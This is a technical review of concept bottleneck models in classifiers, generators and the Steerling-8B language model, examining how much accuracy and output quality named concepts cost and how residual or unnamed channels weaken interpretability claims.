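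### Bottlenecks made of text

Captions offer a stricter test, because the final classifier receives only words. Cagliyan and colleagues used a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to write five captions per image. For ImageNet, they used a model with 8 billion parameters to write three. The table compares their results with those of HybridCBM, a concept model that classifies from image features and adds learned concepts to those listed by a language model.

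| Dataset | Captions only | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 83.7% |
| Birds | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| Flowers | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| Food | 93.7% | 92.6% |

Neither column reports results for a matched black box, and the two systems use different image models. The difference ranges from 15 points behind on flowers to one point ahead on food, perhaps because captions describe food more completely than flowers.

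Cagliyan and colleagues also corrected captions for the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong. Inserting one characteristic phrase of the correct species into each caption raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the captions influence the answer. But choosing the phrase required knowing the species, so a user who needs the classifier could not make the same correction.

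When the input is already text, the encoder doesn't have to turn pixels into words. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottleneck language models, or CB-LLMs, and reported that their text classifiers are competitive with black-box ones. The unnamed channel that Gao and colleagues describe is in the version of CB-LLMs that generates text. The two text tasks in *AnyBottle*, which include sorting news stories by topic, also show little loss of accuracy. Topics may be an easy case, because a few concepts such as "election" or "share price" are almost enough to identify them.

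### When the concepts define the answer

Even a complete list of concepts doesn't help if the model can't detect them. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study two medical tasks where a simple rule turns concepts into a diagnosis. Their system classifies a skin image as melanoma if it detects at least two of seven warning signs, and a chest x-ray as abnormal if it detects at least one of 14 abnormalities. The concepts fully determine the label, so every mistake comes from detecting them incorrectly.

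One concept-based model detects concepts from the internal values of an image generator. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept, regenerate the image and see which region changes. The model's average F1 score for detection, which is high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, was 63% on skin images and 39% on chest x-rays. This equaled the best of the other concept models in the comparison, so showing where a concept is located didn't reduce detection accuracy relative to them, but detection was poor for all of them. The comparison didn't include a black box, so we can't tell from these figures whether using concepts made the diagnoses worse.

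### Where the gap closes

The next table lists the comparisons closest to a matched control. The bird results are from Koh and colleagues, except for the embedding model's, which are from *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. The others are from Tapli and colleagues, with the vision-language model in brackets. "Partly" means that the output depends only on the concept scores, but training lets those scores carry extra information. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

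| Task and model | Concepts | Strict? | Black box | Concept model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, independent training | 112 | Yes | 82.5% | 76.0% | 6.5 |
| Birds, joint training | 112 | Partly | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| Birds, embedding model | 112 vectors | No | 81.7% | 81.8% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 (SAIL) | GPT-3 list | Partly | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 (SigLIP) | GPT-3 list | Partly | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 |
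| ImageNet subset, Perception Encoder (SigLIP) | GPT-3 list | Partly | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 (SAIL) | GPT-3 list | Partly | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |

On the bird dataset, the accuracy gap shrinks as the bottleneck becomes less strict. On the ImageNet subset, it shrinks with better encoders and concept scores. The concept list stays the same, so the improvement can't come from a more complete list. Better scores may detect the listed concepts more accurately or carry more unlisted information, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. The gap is smallest where attributes nearly define the classes, as in the knee grades, and largest for scenes, where a list of visible features apparently misses a lot.

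### Whether people benefit from the concepts

A small loss of accuracy might be worth it if the concepts help people make better decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 participants, split into one group that judged whether emails were fraudulent and another that assigned photographs of sparrows to one of two species. The concept model for each task had six concepts. Each participant saw ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly, and received one of four levels of help.

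| Help from the model | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can edit | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the model's concepts did significantly better on both tasks than people who had no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's label. When the model misjudged an email, however, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

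Participants who could edit the concepts mostly did so for good reason. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of participants in each task never edited anything. When they are excluded, accuracy in the editable sparrow condition rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. People who choose to edit may be more attentive anyway, although excluding non-editors made no difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actually use the controls. They had selected sparrow photographs that showed all six concepts, and many photographs in the bird dataset do not.

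The experiment also doesn't account for the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, because participants in the label-only condition saw the concept model's label rather than a more accurate black box's. Seeing or editing concepts added three or four points in the sparrow task, which could be due to chance. People who saw only a black box's labels might do just as well if those labels were a few points more accurate than the concept model's.

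## Whether image, protein and cell generators keep their quality

In most matched tests, concept-based classifiers lose a few points of accuracy. In the best-known matched test of generators, Ismail and colleagues trained three kinds of image generator with and without a concept layer, and the two versions of each had nearly the same FID. But their layer includes an unnamed channel, and when they removed it from one generator, the images became much worse.

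### A concept layer for generators

The layer takes h, the output of the earlier part of the generator, and computes a vector wᵢ for each of the k concepts. As in concept embedding models, wᵢ mixes a "present" and an "absent" version according to the concept's predicted probability. Ismail and colleagues add an unknown embedding u, which is also computed from h but has no label. The layer joins the k concept vectors and u end to end and passes them to the rest of the generator.

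If each vector has m numbers, the layer outputs m(k + 1) numbers. With eight concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it outputs 144 numbers, 16 of which belong to the unknown embedding.

Training minimises

task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss,

where the designer chooses α and β. The first two terms work as in a concept-based classifier, except that the task loss is whatever the generator would normally use. The orthogonality loss is the average of |cos(wᵢ, u)| over the concepts. It is zero when u is at right angles to every concept vector, and its purpose is to keep u from repeating what the named concepts already encode.

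The vector u can be at right angles to the vector for "smiling" in every case and still reveal exactly whether the face is smiling. This happens if the "smiling" vector is (1, 0) for a smile and (−1, 0) otherwise, while u is (0, 1) for a smile and (0, −1) otherwise. Switching "smiling" off would then leave the same information in u.

A GAN normally generates images from random numbers, which have no concept labels to train on. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an encoder that turns a labelled photograph into a vector, so the concept loss can compare the concept layer's probabilities with the photograph's labels. In StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, one network converts random numbers into a style vector and a second generates the image from it. The concept layer goes between them, so every stage of the second network receives the concepts.

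A diffusion model leaves more ways around the layer. Its denoising network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image in stages to a small middle block and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy details from the shrinking stages directly to the enlarging ones. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe the concept version with equations that amount to

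(h, s) = e(xₜ) and ε = g(w, s),

where xₜ is the noisy image, e is the shrinking half, w is the output of the concept layer, g is the enlarging half, ε is the estimated noise and s is the skipped detail. Since s never passes through the concept layer, the model would have an unnamed channel even without the unknown embedding. Each denoising step also starts from a partly finished image, which already contains details from earlier steps.

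*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that such a layer suits single-step models such as GANs better than diffusion models, which work over many steps. It instead builds the concepts into the compressed space where a latent diffusion model removes noise, so that denoising takes place along concept channels.

### Nearly equal scores

Ismail and colleagues measured image quality at 64 by 64 pixels on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They also tested StyleGAN2 on the bird dataset at 128 by 128. In the face comparison, they kept the architecture, resolution and data preparation fixed, and they computed each FID from 40,000 generated images.

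| Images | Generator | FID, black box | FID, concept layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | StyleGAN2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | +1.1% |
| Faces | Diffusion | 9.1 | 9.3 | +2.2% |
| Faces | VAE | 8.4 | 8.2 | −2.4% |
| Birds | StyleGAN2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | +1.8% |

These are matched controls, which most work on generators lacks, and the differences are tiny. The paper rounds to one decimal place, so the StyleGAN2 gap on faces could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2.

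The controls may have been weak, however, which would make them easier to match. Oueslati and colleagues note that VAEs tend to produce blurry images, yet here the plain VAE has a better FID than either StyleGAN2 or the diffusion model. Those two models may have fallen short of their usual quality.

At higher resolutions, the evidence for quality is a set of samples that Ismail and colleagues show from two models. One is a StyleGAN2 trained on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with eight concepts, and the other is a diffusion model trained at 256 by 256 pixels with 155 concepts, such as artistic styles and fictional characters. They write that the layer does not affect the quality of the faces, but they give no FID for either model.

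### How much the named concepts control

A generator could keep its quality by mostly ignoring its concepts, so it matters whether changing a concept changes the output. Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each concept with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images that lacked it, switched the concept on in the layer, regenerated the images and counted how many now showed it. The table gives the averages for the eight face attributes with the most balanced labels. The last column gives the result for the best standard method they tried with each kind of generator. These methods supply the desired attributes as an input or steer the output towards them.

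| Generator | Concept layer | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| Diffusion | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| VAE | 16.3% | 5.9% |

The concept layer did better in every case, and its advantage grew when the GANs had to learn all 40 attributes, with the concept version scoring 23.1% and the best standard one 2.9%. But the control is still poor, since switching a concept on in the GAN failed about three times in four. Success also varied widely between concepts. "Male" worked 53.7% of the time, but "mouth open" worked only 8.2% of the time, which is worse than one of the standard methods.

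In a separate check, the researchers changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 random images from the VAE and judged by eye that the outputs reflected the changes in 87% of cases. In the classifier test, the same kind of model had succeeded only 14.3% of the time for "male" and 19.4% for "smiling". The classifier test is the better guide to what the layer controls, because it used only images that lacked the concept at the start, while some of the 50 images may already have had the right attribute.

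Control may be low because the unknown embedding determines much of the picture. It may also be low because the concept vectors carry details unrelated to their names, or because the generator learned a weak link between a concept's vectors and its appearance.

### Removing the unnamed channel

Ismail and colleagues then trained a GAN without the unknown embedding, and its FID was 44.1. They call the loss of quality large, and 44.1 is poor compared with the other models' scores, but the exact increase in FID is unknown because the paper doesn't give this GAN's score with the embedding in place. The 9.1 in the table of scores isn't comparable because it belongs to StyleGAN2, and this test used a plainer GAN.

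The paper doesn't name the concept set for this test either, but the test almost certainly used the eight face attributes. The complete GAN had an average control score of 25.6%, the same as the GAN with those eight attributes. The version with 40 attributes scored 23.1%, and the one trained on birds scored 21.3%.

Even without the unknown embedding, this GAN is not a strict bottleneck, because the generator still receives a whole vector for each concept, and those vectors depend on h and can carry unlabelled detail. If all the vectors have the same length, removing the unknown embedding makes the layer only a ninth narrower, so lack of space probably didn't cause the bad images. The generator seems to have relied on the unknown embedding for much of the detail that the eight attributes don't describe. However, GAN training is often unstable, which could explain part of the damage in a single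 run.

Removing the unknown embedding also weakened control, from 25.6% to 16.5%. Control should have improved if the embedding had simply been overriding the concepts. Without it, each concept's vector may have had to encode hair, background and lighting as well, so that switching between its two versions no longer changed only that concept. The classifiers may also have been less accurate on badly drawn faces.

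Together, the results suggest that adding named concepts beside an unnamed channel lowers a generator's output quality only slightly, while relying on a short list of concepts lowers it a lot. This supports the suspicion that the near-equal scores depend on unnamed information. None of the models had a strict bottleneck, so the results don't measure how much one would lower quality.

### What FID can settle

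Each score in the comparison comes from one trained model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much such scores vary by chance. They trained 25 copies of the image generator SiT-B/2 with the same recipe but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights, the order of the training images and the noise added at each training step. They then generated ten sets of images from each copy, and FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69 across the 250 sets.

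Most of this variation came from training. The standard deviation was 0.44 between copies, or about 1.3% of the average score, and only 0.14 between sets of images from the same copy. Generating more images therefore doesn't help much, because it doesn't reduce the variation between copies. Even with larger models and longer training, the standard deviation between copies stayed between roughly 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive and confirming gaps of up to 3% or 4% with several training runs.

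If the models of Ismail and colleagues vary by the same 1.3%, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or about 1.8%. The four gaps in their comparison are between 1.1% and 2.4%, so chance could easily explain them all, including the apparent improvement in the VAE. The comparison does make a large drop in quality unlikely. Allowing for two standard deviations, the drop could be as high as about 6% for the diffusion model, but hardly 20%. These estimates are extrapolations, since Dufour and colleagues tested only one family of diffusion-style models on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and GANs trained on small faces may vary more or less.

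With a standard deviation of 1.3%, detecting a 1% loss in quality at two standard errors would require training about 14 copies of each model. Dufour and colleagues found that tuning guidance, a technique that pushes images towards the requested class, separately for each training and sampling seed reduces the variation to 0.67%. About four copies of each model would then be enough.

More runs would make FID more precise, but FID would still describe only the whole set of images. In *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared FID with a score from Q-Align, a model that rates the quality of individual images. They write that a difference of 0.1 in the Q-Align score is usually visible.

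| Source of images | FID (lower is better) | Quality score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.78 | 2.60 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 2.35 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

The best of the three generators comes close to real photographs on FID, but all three have quality scores well below those of real photographs and barely different from one another. Some classes are much worse than average. At a typical guidance setting, DiT-XL/2 scored about 2.0 on espresso makers, while real photographs of them scored 2.77. The quality score comes from a neural network and can be wrong, but Shao and colleagues found that low-scoring classes often do look blurred or distorted.

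A concept layer could cause this uneven damage. A list of eight face attributes has no entry for hats or for hands near the face, and a generator that drew those badly might still have a good FID because most photographs contain neither. FID can also exaggerate a loss. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching the mix of object classes in ImageNet lowered FID without changing how the images looked. If a concept layer made a generator produce too many smiling faces, FID would rise even if each face looked as good as before.

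FID is therefore reliable enough to show a serious failure at 44.1, but it can't establish that a concept layer with an FID of 9.1 causes no loss of image quality.

### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Kulkarni and colleagues start from a frozen generator because training one from scratch is expensive. Using a frozen generator also avoids much of the variation between training runs. Their concept layer is an autoencoder inside a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the celebrity photographs. The autoencoder compresses the generator's internal vector into eight concepts and the 40 unlabelled numbers, then rebuilds the vector for the second half of the generator.

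The FID rose 24%, from 7.66 for the original generator to 9.52 with the autoencoder. Both versions share the same frozen weights, so differences between training runs of the generator can't explain the increase, which is also far larger than the variation from drawing new samples. This is the clearest measured loss of quality among these image generators, even though the design has an unnamed channel five times as long as its list of concepts.

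The loss may come mostly from compression rather than from the concept labels. Any autoencoder this narrow would rebuild the internal vector imperfectly, and the second half of the generator was not trained to handle the errors. Training another autoencoder of the same width without concept labels would show how much of the 24% comes from compression alone.

The lower-compute concept controller had an FID of 7.65, practically the same as the original generator's. But the controller stays outside the generator, so unsteered images come from the original black box. An equal score is therefore expected and is no evidence about how bottlenecks affect quality.

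### Removing the unlabelled numbers

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, object that unlabelled numbers make a generator harder to understand and control. Their model, later renamed CoBELa, has neither the 40 numbers nor the part that rebuilds the internal vector. It uses an energy function instead, which assigns low values to internal vectors that are likely and high values to unlikely ones. It works with a frozen StyleGAN2 and eight concepts:

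1. The generator produces an internal vector v and an image, and an existing classifier labels the image for each concept.
2. The researchers add noise to v and train a network to predict the concepts from the noisy vector. The network turns its predictions into one energy value per concept, and the total energy is their sum.
3. The same training shapes the total energy so that its slope shows how to move a noisy vector back towards a realistic one.
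4. To generate an image, the model starts from a random vector and repeatedly moves it down the slope of Σ wₖeₖ, where eₖ is the energy for concept k. The weight wₖ is 1 to switch a concept on and −0.001 to negate it.
5. The frozen second half of StyleGAN2 draws an image from the final vector.

In Kim and colleagues' model, some information reaches the image without passing through the eight concepts, so the concepts aren't a strict bottleneck, although the paper says that all information passes through them. The network that produces the image receives the whole final vector, and the energy network takes a whole vector as input at every step. The design removes the learned unlabelled numbers, and the random starting vector instead supplies whatever the concepts leave open.

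On 5,000 generated images, the model had an FID of 9.74, compared with 9.77 for the concept autoencoder, a 0.3% difference that is too small to mean anything. The model's images matched the intended concepts 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the autoencoder's. The paper gives no score for StyleGAN2 without a concept model. It claims, from looking at edited images, that no information leaks from unlabelled channels, but it reports no measurement of leakage.

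In a workshop poster about the same model, Kim and colleagues report an FID of 6.47 on the faces, while the autoencoder's score is still 9.77 and both concept accuracies are unchanged. They don't explain the improvement. They also add results for birds, where the new model has an FID of 5.37 and a concept accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 8.37 and 75.6% for the autoencoder. A score of 6.47 on the faces would be better than the 7.66 that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the original generator. The difference could be a real improvement, for instance if the energy function avoids unlikely vectors that produce bad faces, or it could come from a different way of computing FID. Scoring the unmodified generator on the same 5,000 random starting points would help to show which.

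### Passing an image through words

A written description is a much richer set of concepts than eight attributes. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, tested how much of an image's content is preserved when it is described in words. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate an image for each of 150 prompts from a public collection. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, described each image, and the image model then generated a new one from the description alone.

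The new pictures differed considerably from the old ones. The average distance was 0.635 on LPIPS, which compares images by the internal values of a recognition network and is 0 for identical images. The distance was above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for substantial degradation, in 99.3% of pairs. The average was 0.355 on SSIM, a measure of shared structure that is 1 for identical images. Colour changed less, with about 20% of pairs exceeding the threshold for a large change.

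These measures compare the second picture with the first, so they show how faithful the copy is but don't measure how good it looks. The descriptions were often long and specific. One listed the flasks on a laboratory table and the colours of the sky outside the window, but no description can fix the position of every object. The experiment also didn't compare two pictures made from the same original prompt as a control. Those would differ too, because the image model uses random numbers, so we can't tell how much of the distance between the first and second pictures comes from the words.

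Lossy compression involves the same trade-off between realism and faithful copying. A description may be enough for someone who wants a convincing picture of a stone temple by the sea, but losing the layout of an existing photograph is a serious loss of quality for someone editing it, and would hardly affect FID.

### Proteins, molecules and cells

Biologists often care about a few measurable properties, which makes named concepts attractive. Ismail and colleagues give the example of a researcher adjusting a protein's heat stability and toxicity. Their 2024 experiments used only images, but members of the same group later applied the idea to proteins in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025).

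A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a language model can treat the chain like a sentence by learning to fill in hidden positions. The protein models have a layer with more than 700 concepts and range from 24 million to 3 billion parameters. A linear layer turns the concept module's output into scores for the possible amino acids, so a researcher can read how each concept affects each score. The measure of quality is perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely amino acids.

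The paper reports perplexity comparable to that of ordinary protein models. Perplexity is a more demanding test than FID in one respect, because it measures predictions at particular positions in particular proteins, where random noise can't replace missing information. But these models also have an unnamed part beside the concepts, and training discourages it from repeating them. The result therefore extends the finding about hybrids from small images to proteins, but it doesn't show how well 700 named properties would predict a sequence by themselves. A few hundred properties of a whole protein, such as its function or overall charge, can't determine which amino acid belongs at a given position.

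*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the approach to small molecules, represented as graphs of atoms and bonds, and notes that the formulation does not require image data. The paper describes a layer inside the decoder and a concept controller, which steers the internal vector of an already trained generator along a gradient. As with faces, the distinction matters because a generator with only a controller can keep its quality without passing anything through the concepts.

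Andersson and colleagues (2026) work on single cells, where each example is a list of activity levels for thousands of genes. Two cells with the same labels, such as cell type and drug treatment, can still differ in many genes. A strict generator would have to produce those differences from noise. It might reproduce the overall mix of cells well but predict poorly how a particular cell would respond to a drug, so a fair test needs to measure both.

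### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows how quality changes with the number of concepts when the generator has only those concepts to work from. Ismail and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one GAN, with one number of concepts, at very low resolution. FlexTok shows how quality changes with the number of codes at 256 by 256 pixels, but its codes are learned and have no names.

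A direct test would train the same modern generator, at 512 by 512 pixels or more, with lists of perhaps 20, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 concepts. Each concept would be strictly yes or no, so that its value couldn't carry any other information, and the generator would have no unknown embedding and no skip connections around the concept layer. Researchers would generate new images from combinations of concepts found in photographs held back from training. Otherwise, with 10,000 concepts, the generator could score well by memorising which training photograph goes with each combination, since almost every photograph has a unique one.

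The experiment needs one version with random noise and one without, because a flat curve in the version with noise could mean that the generator ignores its concepts. Without noise, every difference between two images has to come from a named concept, so sixteen binary concepts would allow 65,536 images, barely more than a stable FID usually requires. The noise-free curve would show how many named concepts it takes to reproduce the variety of real photographs.

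Two controls would help explain the curve: the unrestricted generator, and a model with the same number of yes-or-no units that lets training decide what they mean. The second would separate the quality lost to a narrow layer from the quality lost to naming its units. With five training runs for each model and a standard deviation of 1.3%, a gap would have to be about 1.6% to stand out from chance. The researchers should also rate individual images and switch each concept on and off to check that the picture changes to match. If the named version without noise came close to both controls at a few thousand concepts, a strict bottleneck could produce good images. If the unnamed units matched the unrestricted generator but the named concepts didn't, the remaining gap would come from using concepts that people can name.

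## How much of Steerling-8B's output runs through named concepts

Steerling-8B is the main large-scale test of named concepts in a text generator. Its concept module has 33,732 labelled ("known") concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ("unknown") ones. Madsen and colleagues report that both groups together account for about 89% of the finished model's output scores and the residual for the rest, but they don't give the share for the known concepts alone. An engineer who ran the model on one short sentence put that share at about 10%.

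### How the module splits the hidden state

At each position in a text, the main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model sends h straight to its final layer, which has a list of weights W_y for each token y in the vocabulary. The layer gives each token a score, or logit, of hᵀW_y, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Steerling-8B adds two small networks that read h. One gives each known concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, and the other gives each unknown concept j an activation uⱼ. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers, written Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module adds up the embeddings in proportion to the activations and calls what is left over the residual:

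k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û.

It then passes the sum h̄ = k̂ + û + ε to the final layer. That layer is linear, so every logit splits exactly into three parts:

logit of y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y.

The first part splits into one term, kᵢKᵢᵀW_y, for each known concept. A user can therefore see, for example, how much the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" added to the score of the word "lease". To keep the number of terms small, Madsen and colleagues later limited the sums to the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations at each token.

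The definition of the residual has an important consequence. Substituting it into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

When the model is in use, the final layer receives exactly what it would have received without the concept module. The module splits the hidden state into concept contributions and a residual that add up to the original state. This holds even with the limit of 160 concepts, because the residual includes whatever the omitted concepts would have supplied. Replacing every concept embedding in the finished model with random numbers would leave the text unchanged, because the recalculated residual would make up the difference. For the same reason, a user who edits a concept must hold the residual fixed, or it will cancel the edit.

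Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a stricter earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Its module passed on only k̂ + û, and they wrote that this cut the direct path from the hidden state to the output. Adding the residual restores that path.

The module also comes after all the layers that carry information from one word to another, and none of those layers takes the concepts as input. The itemised list can show which concepts favoured "lease" over "house" once the hidden state was complete, but not how the model arrived at that state. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim the whole model is understandable.

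### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for general text, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a system they call Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
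2. A second network turned each distinct tag into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should end up together.
3. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each group belonged together. The researchers discarded about 17,000 groups, and the model wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others.
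4. Over several rounds, the researchers merged groups that meant nearly the same thing, which left about 33,600 concepts. They added roughly 126 further labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.
5. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts, and it labelled 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels became less accurate at each stage. A judge model rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the text is moderately related to the concept. The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the merged concepts, and 2.94 for the smaller model's predictions on new text. Human ratings on matching samples were about 0.4 points higher.

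Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts by showing nine people lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept. Participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that the list was incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged between 2.08 and 2.72. These results are good evidence that most of the names describe real patterns in text, but they don't show what the units in Steerling-8B encode, since Atlas produced the names before the model existed.

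### How training encourages the use of concepts

Since the module leaves the hidden state unchanged in use, any incentive to rely on concepts has to come from training. The training loss has four parts:

L = L_language + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_reconstruction + λ₃L_independence.

The language loss is the usual cross-entropy on hidden tokens, calculated from h̄.

The concept loss compares the known activations with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't show which words express the concept, so the module first combines its activations for concept c over the chunk's hidden tokens t:

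P(c appears) = 1 − Π(1 − k_{c,t}).

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk is enough to make the result high, so the loss doesn't measure whether the concept is active at the right word.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the known ones leave out. The target for the unknown part is û* = h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part calculated from the correct labels, and the loss is the squared distance between û and û*. The independence loss penalises the unknown part for varying in step with the known part across tokens. It detects only linear relationships, so it can miss other kinds of shared information.

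These definitions show what the residual contains. Since h = k̂* + û*,

ε = (k̂* − k̂) + (û* − û),

which is the error in the known part plus the error in the unknown part. Better predictions from either group tend to shrink the residual. But the reconstruction loss updates only the network that predicts the unknown concepts, so the residual can shrink because that network has become better at copying the hidden state, without the named concepts doing any more work.

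Residual dropout more directly encourages the model to use its concepts. During training, it randomly blanks part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. h̄ then no longer equals h, and a model that kept essential information only in the residual would make worse predictions. However, dropout doesn't encourage the model to use known concepts over unknown ones.

The researchers also use teacher forcing, which replaces some of the model's own values with correct ones during training. Here, k̂* replaces k̂ with a probability that starts at 1, falls to 0.5 during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and reaches 0 by the end of mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. The replacement prevents the language loss from training the known activations to leak extra information, but once the probability reaches 0, the loss can influence what every activation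 carries.

A similar schedule replaces û with û*. When both replacements happen together, the substituted terms add up to h regardless of the labels, so early training doesn't force predictions through the concepts either.

The concept loss ends at 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because nearly every concept is absent from any given chunk. In the researchers' own check, the smaller labelling model predicted about eight concepts per chunk. If that is typical, a model that gave all 33,732 concepts the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

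### What happens without the residual

Removing the residual during training makes the module a real constraint, because the final layer then receives only k̂ + û. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, levelled off near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual cut the model's lead over chance by nearly half. Validation loss, measured on text held back from training, also stayed clearly worse. The researchers kept the residual because of this gap.

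This is the most direct evidence of how much a stricter bottleneck reduces Steerling's performance, and it probably understates the loss from using named concepts alone. The model without a residual still had its unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one, so a version with only the known concepts would have even less information.

A second test shows how the residual can hide a change in the concepts. In Steerling-8B, a full table of unknown embeddings would contain 101,196 × 4,096 numbers, or about 414 million. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues write the table as the product of two smaller matrices, U = AB, where A has 256 columns and B has 256 rows. A and B together contain about 27 million numbers.

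The shortcut limits û to combinations of the 256 rows of B. However many unknown concepts are active, û can therefore vary in at most 256 independent directions in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. The known concepts or the residual must account for the rest. In the smaller model, the shortcut lowered the concepts' share of the output scores from about 0.90 to 0.80 but didn't reduce measured capability. This is consistent with the residual making up for the concepts' smaller contribution. Good benchmark scores therefore can't show how well the concepts describe the hidden state.

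The release post reports that scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly when Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished Steerling-8B. This is compatible with the smaller model's result, because the smaller model was trained without a residual, whereas Steerling-8B was trained with one, parts of which were sometimes missing. Many of these benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests, so they may miss declines that cross-entropy would reveal.

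The finished model therefore seems not to need much of its residual on those tasks. But without the residual, its predictions still come from both known and unknown concepts, so the test doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute.

### The share that runs through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the use of concepts with a score called concept contribution. For a token y, it is

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|),

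averaged over predictions on held-out text. A score of 1 means that the residual contributes nothing. The next table gives this score after each stage of training, along with two others. The alignment score is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a known concept favours match its name. The last row is the independence loss, where lower values mean less overlap between the known and unknown parts.

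| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment with names | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Concept contribution rose from 0.62 during pretraining and kept rising at every later stage. But three parts of equal size would score 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The known and unknown parts overlapped more after instruction training, which teaches the model to answer requests. If both parts carry the same information, attributing a prediction to one or the other is partly arbitrary.

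The absolute values in the formula can also mislead. Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The logit is 2 and the concept contribution is 11/12, or 0.92, even though the residual alone equals half of the logit. The measure also counts effects that don't change the model's predictions. If the unknown concepts add 5 to every token's logit, the probabilities stay the same, but the concept contribution goes up.

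The larger problem is that the score pools known and unknown concepts. A token whose logit came 1% from known concepts and 88% from unknown ones would score the same as one with the proportions reversed.

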